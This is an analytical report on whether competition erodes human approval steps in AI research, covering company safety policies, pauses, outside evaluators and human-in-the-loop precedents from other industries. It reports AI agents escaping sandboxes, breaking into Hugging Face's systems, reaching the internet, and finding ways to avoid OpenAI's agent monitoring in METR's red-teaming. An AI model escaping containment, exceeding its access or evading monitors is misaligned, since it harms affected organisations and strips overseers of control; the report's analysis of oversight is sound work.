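The lead may be easier to lose than these figures suggest. Parrack calls it practically illusory if other countries can steal the models or copy the methods behind them, and argues that slower development would give companies time to improve their security. Better algorithms also reduce the advantage of having more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a developer with a tenth of its computing power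 would catch up in a little over two years. A leader that only paused for approvals would keep its lead much longer.

The argument's main weakness when applied to approval steps is that it compares countries. An American company's closest rivals are mostly other American companies with access to the same supply of chips. The national lead over China doesn't give any of them a reason to wait while the others go ahead, though it does make it safer for the US government to impose the same delay on all of them.

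### When failures cost more than approvals

An approval can save time if it prevents a longer delay. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them.

If a failure would set a company back 30 days, a three-day approval step saves as much time as it takes when it prevents one such failure in every ten uses. Faster AI does not change that rate, because both delays are measured in calendar days. But it may change how often an approval prevents a failure. One approval in ten might well prevent a month-long setback when each covers three months of human-speed work and precedes a risky training run. If agents finish a cycle every day and every cycle needs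 approval, nobody could expect a tenth of the approvals to prevent such a setback. This favours requiring approval at the few most dangerous points rather than for every cycle.

Approvals might not have prevented OpenAI's failures. In the Hugging Face case, agents broke out of a test environment, which an executive asked to approve the tests might not have foreseen. A failure also slows a company only if someone halts the work, and OpenAI chose some of its pauses itself. A company that had given up approvals to save time might be just as reluctant to pause after an accident, and would then lose less time to its carelessness.

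Much of the damage also falls on other people. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's systems, that firm pays for part of the cleanup, and liability shifts only part of that cost back to the company. So even a company that calculates its own costs perfectly will take less care than would be best for society.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

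Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom is real too, and sees this as a way to counteract it. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence on the others if it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The mechanism is believable, because top researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence comes from Amodei, who gives no figures and whose company, Anthropic, benefits from the story. Anthropic is not the only source for the general idea, since Critch cites independent policy research which found that industries have raced to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

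The idea has two weaknesses when applied to approval steps. First, recruits and customers can read a published rule, but they can't see whether the person who signs has read the evidence. A company competing on speed could therefore keep the signature to satisfy them and drop the judgement behind it. Second, recruits' bargaining power comes from the company's need for them. If AI does most of the research, losing a talented applicant will matter less to the company, and by then approvals will also delay its work more. Customers may keep their influence for longer, particularly banks and governments that a careless supplier would harm.

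### A common rule

If every company has to wait three days for approval, the industry moves more slowly, but the wait doesn't put any company behind its rivals.

Many people inside the companies want something of this kind. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

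The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

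The letter is good evidence that people who make these decisions feel the pressure and would like to escape it, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular rule, since signing committed nobody to anything. The missing company also matters because a rule that leaves out one serious competitor gives all the others a reason to ignore it.

The companies can't simply agree on a rule among themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust problems, and agreements between rivals to hold back are generally suspect under competition law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that binds them all at once and includes a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

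Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules within one country. The US already makes aircraft manufacturers and drug companies prove that their products are safe to an agency that doesn't compete with them, and the companies keep their trade secrets. An agency could review AI companies' safety cases in the same way. No comparable neutral body exists between countries. If an international agency reviewed an American company's safety case, the US government would worry that some of its staff were passing the details to China, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about the US if the agency reviewed a Chinese company's.

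### Why a common rule needs verification

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that it could verify. Verification is essential because a company that waits while its rivals secretly continue is in the same position as one that waits alone, but doesn't know it.

Anthropic explains that a pause would be hard to verify because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many other uses, and a developer that continued while the rest paused could take the lead. Someone would also have to define what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Governments have solved such problems before, for example in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that building the inspection systems and the trust took decades. A single company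 could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks that would do little more than change which company leads.

An approval step is in some ways harder to verify than a pause. An inspector would have to know that a run took place, that a person approved it beforehand, and that the person really judged it. Chip and electricity use leave traces of the run, but the only trace of the approval is the company's own record, which shows little about whether the person really judged the run. Amodei regards outside evaluators with employee-level access as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They could at least watch how approvals happen, compare the times in the records, and talk to the people who signed.

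China and the US seem unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their leading companies. An international agreement would more plausibly limit computing power, because the most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably be confident for at least a few years that nobody was building dangerous AI in secret. Research into better algorithms would be much harder to monitor, and monitoring it thoroughly might require frighteningly intrusive surveillance. A rule requiring a person to approve each large training run therefore has much better prospects within one country than between two.

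The temptation to cheat also grows with automation. If AI worked a hundred times faster and training took a month, a company that secretly skipped a common three-day approval would be 10% faster than the companies that obeyed. If training took almost no time, it would be 4.3 times as fast. Inspectors who were good enough in the first case might be inadequate in the second. This is a strong reason to build the tools early, as the employees asked, while cheating still gains a company little.

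### Conditions that can be observed

The two sides disagree mostly about facts, and outsiders could check some of them.

| Condition | What it favours | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals take up much of the research cycle | Erosion | Only if companies publish how long approvals take |
| No longer delay remains, such as training | Erosion | Partly, from the size and length of large runs |
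| Faster research brings a lasting lead | Erosion | Slowly, from revenue, funding and test results |
| The careful company's lead exceeds the delay | Survival | Roughly, from public tests and estimates of computing power |
| Failures cost the company that causes them | Survival | Yes, once the failure is public |
| Recruits and customers can recognise real approval | Survival | Poorly |
| A rule binds every serious rival and someone enforces it | Survival | The rule is public, but compliance needs inspectors |

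The conditions under which competition would remove approval steps do not all hold yet. Large training runs still take weeks or months, and research is perhaps twice as fast as it was, not a hundred times. There is also no common rule with inspectors, which is the most important condition for approval steps to survive. For now, approvals of large runs survive because they add little delay, but they will be harder to keep if training gets shorter or approvals become more frequent.

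Companies could make competition's effect on approval steps much easier to track by publishing when the team behind each large run asked for approval and when it received an answer. If the wait fell from three days to three hours while the runs grew larger, competition would probably be weakening the approval step, even if someone still signed off on every run.

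## What AI companies have done with their own safety gates

If competition weakens approval steps, the safety rules AI companies write for themselves should weaken first, because a company can change them without anyone else's consent. Some of these rules did weaken in 2025 and 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed important work on their own, although both have argued that a company that slows down alone falls behind.

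### Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed stricter protection than Anthropic could provide, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the danger was theft, delete it. Anthropic would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

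Anthropic qualified the promise in a footnote, saying it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

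Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved security against theft by governments to the recommendations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

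Neither promise covers the situation the competition argument is about, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it. The first promise also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead and its rivals kept working, the promise would require at most about two months of delay.

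The new policy also changed when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told of a decision. Under version 2.2, the two approvers had to inform them before going ahead with a deployment. Now the approvers inform them promptly after approving a Risk Report. The old policy also required a written case, once AI could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. The current threshold for automated research is much higher. AI would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress would have to accelerate dramatically.

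Anthropic added Risk Reports, some outside review, and a public list of safety goals against which it grades itself. GovAI came to see the new version fairly positively, because it would rather the company be honest about limits than make a promise it would not keep. But it thought Anthropic could have added easy commitments of its own, such as requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain level of ability.

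### Why the promise went

Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, so a common rule was unlikely.

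Anthropic gives competition as the main reason in its policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition seems to be the best explanation for why Anthropic gave up its promise to wait for safeguards. Vague thresholds are a reason to find a better way of deciding when a model is dangerous. If a safeguard is impossible, a company that promised to wait for it may have to wait for years. Neither problem is a reason to give up the promise unless waiting would put the company too far behind its rivals. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careless rival overtakes it, had not yet arisen. It gave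 up the promise because it expected to fall behind.

The change made less difference in practice than on paper. GovAI's reviewers had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the change did not lower any safeguard then in place. They also say the old rule was flawed because it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

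An earlier, less noticed revision did affect a safeguard that was about to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and put the standard into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much. That may be right, but a company that found its own standard too hard to meet in time would also have had a reason to narrow it.

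### What companies may do if a rival is careless

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

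In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's conditions limit how far its safeguards can fall, but they tie that limit to the least careful company. If three companies' safeguards rated 9, 7 and 3 on some scale and the first two had OpenAI's clause, each of those two could fall to just above 3 and still be more protective than the third. They would also have to judge that this added little risk, but that is easy to argue once a dangerous model is already on the market.

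OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause; doing so would require a public announcement. When its model Astra reached the framework's highest danger level, the company required stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework, so the clause may not survive in its present form. If the new version kept the exit but dropped the requirement to stay ahead of the careless rival, that would be good evidence for the competition argument.

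### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions such reports and OpenAI's reply. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

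Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period does not always mean less testing. But some evidence can't be gathered any faster. A trial of whether a model helps people with laboratory work, for example, takes as long as the work itself. Anthropic found that by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were already available. As releases come closer together, companies have to rely more on quick tests, but the quick tests in biology had stopped producing clear results.

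Anthropic has also loosened the link between releases and full assessments. Until October 2024, a model needed a full assessment after three months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic then extended this to six months because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still aimed to finish each assessment within about a month. Under version 3, the main reports follow a schedule separate from releases, and significantly more capable models get their own analyses.

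*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI confirmed those abilities on 1 September and had released the model by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned the launch. The release therefore came at most five weeks after the public warning. Testing had started before the warning, so the whole process took longer, but Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated so dangerous.

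Competition is the most likely reason companies have shortened testing, and automation makes the shorter testing periods easier to defend. But there is little evidence, because companies do not routinely publish how long testers had with each model. Publishing the start and end dates of testing would take them very little effort.

### OpenAI stops and starts again

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 fit the competition argument less well, because the company was under heavy commercial pressure at the time. 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai, in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

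The best explanation for the August pause is an incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) makes this connection in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also mentions the attack. New evidence that Astra was approaching the framework's highest danger level also contributed. In September, OpenAI paused again after another model in training reached the internet.

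OpenAI also accepted a computing overhead that continues after the pauses. It estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. If all research computing carried that overhead, about 17% less would be left for the research itself. Under the formula Tadepalli used, research would then be about 8% slower. Requiring a three-day approval before each month-long training run would slow a company's research by roughly as much, if AI did everything else a hundred times faster.

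The pauses had limits. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. When Astra reached the highest danger level, OpenAI added safeguards and delayed the release somewhat, but still released the model. It became so popular that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power.

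刘 reports that some people online suspected companies might start calling a pause a safety measure when a training run was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference. But a failed run would not explain why OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models in September as well as training them.

After stopping on its own, OpenAI tried to get other companies to join it. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want the first check to be whether people can monitor a model well enough. A measure of how well the model predicts text would help determine when that check is due. OpenAI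 did not say where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause.

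Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and no careful rival had forced it. The best explanation is that Anthropic expected regulation, or at least hoped for it. Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he proposes in the same essay. Anthropic can ask Congress more convincingly to limit the speed of AI development if it has already accepted a limit itself. It would also benefit from a law that made its competitors wait.

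Anthropic may have been able to make the gesture because it was doing well. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows how far ahead it is gives up some of that lead for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but the essay gives no figures. The model fits OpenAI's August pause much less well, since OpenAI was behind in revenue and under pressure to catch up.

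The training delay holds up a future model while smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters estimate that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The release pause could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but the company can still use an unreleased model for capability research after the 14-day wait. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters are good enough to end the pause. Neither measure commits the company to do the same for the model after next.

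### Outside evaluators

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access to the company as its own staff. It compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also set out how to settle disputes, talk to employees and disclose conflicts of interest.

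These arrangements let evaluators investigate and publish their findings but, as announced, don't let them stop a training run or a release. Comparing them to bank examiners therefore slightly overstates their power, because an examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. Redactions can also remove much of a report's value, as they did with METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

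Publication can still be useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, also from October, describes how two researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given OpenAI an urgent reason to make this change, so the researchers were only partly responsible for it.

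Regulation and competition probably both helped bring the evaluators in. Early in the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them, and the White House then advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI announced its agreements about a month after Anthropic. It may have been responding to Anthropic, as in Amodei's race to the top, or it may have expected the government to ask for evaluators soon.

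### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend partly on what employees are willing to say. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

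The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher could break a rule about confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. The public evidence does not show whether the rule was reasonable, whether the three broke it, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had shared similar information for another purpose. It is therefore too weak to attribute the dismissals to competition, although a company in a close race has more reason to guard its secrets.

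Eleven days before the announcement, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, which rely on a colleague's written dissent to show senior leaders what is wrong with a training run. If employees believe, even mistakenly, that objecting is dangerous, they may write a milder report. The file would look complete, but the leaders would approve the run without hearing the strongest case against it.

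Clear protection for people who object would help. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of its scaling policy, lets them report anonymously, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. These protections cover an employee who thinks the company has broken a rule, but it is less clear whether they cover one who thinks the rule is too weak or who wants to take the question to an outside evaluator.

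Objectors also need to see the evidence. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, which could be as few as 6% of its staff. The rest still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can now notice if something is missing.

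### Which gates have led to a refusal

A safety rule is hard to judge until following it costs the company something. The public record contains few such tests.

| Rule or practice | What happened to it | Publicly known costly refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general promise to stop if it can't make a model safe | Removed in February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's promises to delay when it leads or when all rivals are careful | Added in February 2026 | None |
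| OpenAI's highest danger level | Applied to Astra; framework under revision | Some delay, then release |
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | In the April 2025 framework; under revision | Not applicable, since it only loosens rules |
| Individual vetoes over OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs | Added in September 2026 | None |
| The OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release | Kept since the 2025 restructuring | None |
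| OpenAI's pauses after incidents | Decided case by case | Two, in August and September 2026 |
| Anthropic's training delay and release pause | Decided in November 2026 | Both still in effect in early December |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Added in October and November 2026 | They have no announced power to refuse |

The costly stops in this table came from management. Altman and Amodei announced the main ones themselves, and each could defend his to investors as the company's own choice. No public case exists of a safety officer, committee or board stopping a large training run that the chief executive wanted to continue. Until one does, outsiders can't know whether these approval steps would stop a chief executive who is in a hurry.

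## How long human steps have lasted in other industries

Approval steps in AI research are only a few years old, too new to show how long such steps last. Other industries have kept people in tasks that a machine could do, or that its makers said it could do, sometimes for decades. The best-known cases are probably not typical, so how often people stayed in them is weak evidence of whether AI research will keep its approval steps. The cases are more useful for learning why people were kept or removed.

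### The second airline pilot

Airliners began landing automatically in passenger service in the 1960s. By 2020, Airbus had flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands hovering over the controls, according to the British magazine FLYER. European rules still require at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft.

From 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two ways of using fewer pilots. One pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, or one pilot could eventually fly the whole trip. Either arrangement would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. AviTrader (2023) reported that an EASA official, Boiardi, thought the most advanced aircraft, such as the A350, would be suitable for solo flying in cruise.

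The study did not support this. EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" even for the cruise. The main problems were noticing that the lone pilot had become incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks. These problems have little to do with how well the autopilot flies, and the second pilot is there largely for the rare flight when something happens to the first.

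Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that EASA had also postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the study as completed but puts on hold the work on rules for "smart cockpits", which would have to come first, so even 2030 now looks optimistic.

Pilots' unions are the main defenders of the second pilot. The International Transport Workers' Federation has brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the same campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The cost of a second pilot is mostly pay. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without any pilots could be worth about $35 billion a year to the industry, and the second pilot accounts for part of that. But the two-pilot rule binds every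 airline, so none can undercut the others by dropping one.

Unions have not always won. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as a third crew member. The main American pilots' union pressed for a crew of three on the new generation of jets, but it accepted two after a US presidential task force found in 1981 that two pilots could fly them safely. The task force was independent and had evidence, so it could settle a question that the manufacturers could not.

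In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended an exemption that had let a single pilot fly some older Cessna Citation business jets, so they again need a second pilot. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions, and the German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) also mentions fatal accidents. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) notes that business aviation and owners' groups have questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it.

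This is an unusual case of a human step coming back. It was possible partly because the two-pilot requirement was still in force, so the regulator only had to withdraw an exception. That is much easier than writing a new rule against an industry's wishes.

### Train crews and driverless metros

The average crew on an American freight train fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two who remain are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with anything unusual. Until 2024, no federal regulation set a minimum crew size, and minimums came largely from union contracts and some state laws.

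The federal rule began with a disaster in July 2013, when a train with a one-person crew lost numerous tank cars of crude oil in Lac-Mégantic, Canada, and 47 people died. Canada's accident investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented it. But later that year, a larger crew in North Dakota helped keep another oil train fire from getting out of control, and together the two accidents made a persuasive case for larger crews.

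It still took more than a decade to get a rule:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposes a two-person minimum |
| 2019 | The FRA withdraws the proposal, citing a lack of data, and tries to override state crew laws |
| 2021 | A federal appeals court strikes down the withdrawal |
| 2022 | The FRA proposes a new rule |
| 2024 | The rule takes effect |
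| 2026 | Another appeals court upholds it by two votes to one |

FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* describes the 2021 decision, in which the judges objected that the FRA had gone from proposing a minimum crew of two to imposing a maximum of one. About 13,500 people and organisations commented on the 2022 proposal, and more than 98.5% of the comments supported it.

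The rule still allows one-person crews. Small railroads can keep the ones they already had, and can start new ones by notifying the FRA if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads have to submit a risk assessment, wait through 60 days of public comment, and convince the FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The agency normally decides within 120 days. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted that before the rule, a railroad could drop the second person without telling the FRA.

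The FRA estimated the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, which is tiny for an industry this size. The railroads said this ignored the largest cost, the wages they could otherwise have saved, but the court found they had no good evidence of how large that was. No American railroad can escape the rule by itself, but the railroads also worried about competition from trucks, and submitted a study warning that automation could give trucks a cost advantage over trains.

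The opponents' best argument is that little evidence supports the rule. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says that one-person crews have operated safely, that no substantial data show a second person is necessary, and that Congress had declined to pass such a requirement. The court largely accepted that there was little statistical evidence, but held that the agency could rely on research into what crews do and on first-hand accounts of near misses, because waiting for proof would mean waiting for crashes. It also noted that the automatic collision-prevention system does not perform all of a conductor's safety functions, and that securing a train by hand brake needs a second person.

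The rule has survived a change of president. Joe Biden's administration issued it, and the train drivers' union BLET gave Donald Trump's administration "full credit" for defending it in court. An organised workforce that both parties want to please can protect a human step better than a strong safety case can.

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but almost sixty years later a person still sits in the cab, operates the doors and starts the train. Some other railways run without drivers. Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris finished automating Line 1, its busiest, by the end of 2012 and moved the drivers to other work. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains on its own tracks in the Australian outback since about 2018.

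Metros compete with one another very little, so a city can keep its drivers for decades at no cost except their pay. Converting an old line is also expensive, because it usually needs new signals and platform doors. A new line is easier to run without drivers, partly because it has no existing drivers to resist automation.

### Lift operators

People often cite lift operators as the example of a job that outlived its purpose by half a century. Push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves appeared in the 1890s, but operators were still common in large American buildings in the 1950s.

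The delay in replacing lift operators was shorter than the early arrival of push-button lifts suggests. Those lifts answered one call at a time, which worked in a small apartment house but could not have handled the morning rush in an office tower. In tall buildings, operators decided where to stop, and a dispatcher on the ground floor coordinated the cars. Control systems that could run a group of lifts without operators came into use around 1950, and most operators disappeared within about twenty years.

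The arrival of group control explains the timing of the switch to automatic lifts at least as well as the strike that popular histories often credit. In September 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York stopped work and left thousands of people without lifts, which may have made owners keener to automate. Passengers' fear of riding alone is another common explanation, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered. The striking operators had a union, which could bargain over pay and layoffs but couldn't stop a developer from ordering automatic lifts for a new building.

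Lift operators cost landlords little beyond their wages. A landlord who installed automatic lifts saved those wages at once, and other landlords could do the same. No national law prevented this. Failures were visible, but modern lifts had so many automatic safety devices that removing the operator rarely caused a serious one.

Automation rarely eliminates a whole occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen compared the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those in later censuses and found that only one, the lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. But approval steps are tasks, and individual tasks disappear far more often than whole jobs, so his finding is weak evidence that approval steps will last.

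### Sedation and diagnosis by machine

In medicine, a Johnson & Johnson sedation machine called Sedasys won regulatory approval but failed in the market. It gave patients the sedative propofol during routine examinations of the bowel or stomach while monitoring their breathing. In a randomised trial of 1,000 patients that Daniel Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, patients sedated with Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in blood oxygen than those who received the usual drugs from the examining team.

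The US Food and Drug Administration rejected the Sedasys sedation machine in 2010. It approved the machine in 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the machine cost about $150 per procedure, compared with up to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because too few hospitals had bought it.

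American anaesthetists had opposed the Sedasys sedation machine from the start, and it threatened a profitable part of their work. Their opposition was only part of the reason so few providers used it. Many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than the machine could give. Insurers often paid the anaesthetist, so a hospital that bought the machine did not necessarily keep the savings. Providers were free to use Sedasys to undercut their competitors, but hardly any found that worthwhile.

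AI that reads images has done better. In 2018, the same agency allowed IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, to give a result without a doctor interpreting the picture. In the main trial, it caught 87% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. The circumstances were favourable because many people with diabetes never get the eye examination they need, so the system was mostly used where there would have been no examination, and patients who test positive are referred to a specialist.

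Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial in which an AI from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the AI can act alone. An approval step that ends after a fixed number of cases suits a task that produces hundreds of similar cases in a short time. It doesn't suit the approval of large training runs, because a company might need a century to complete 250 of them.

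### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear launch is the closest of these cases to an approval kept by choice, because a machine could have given the order decades ago. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the country decided against full automation. Perimeter, the system it put into service in 1985, left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker.

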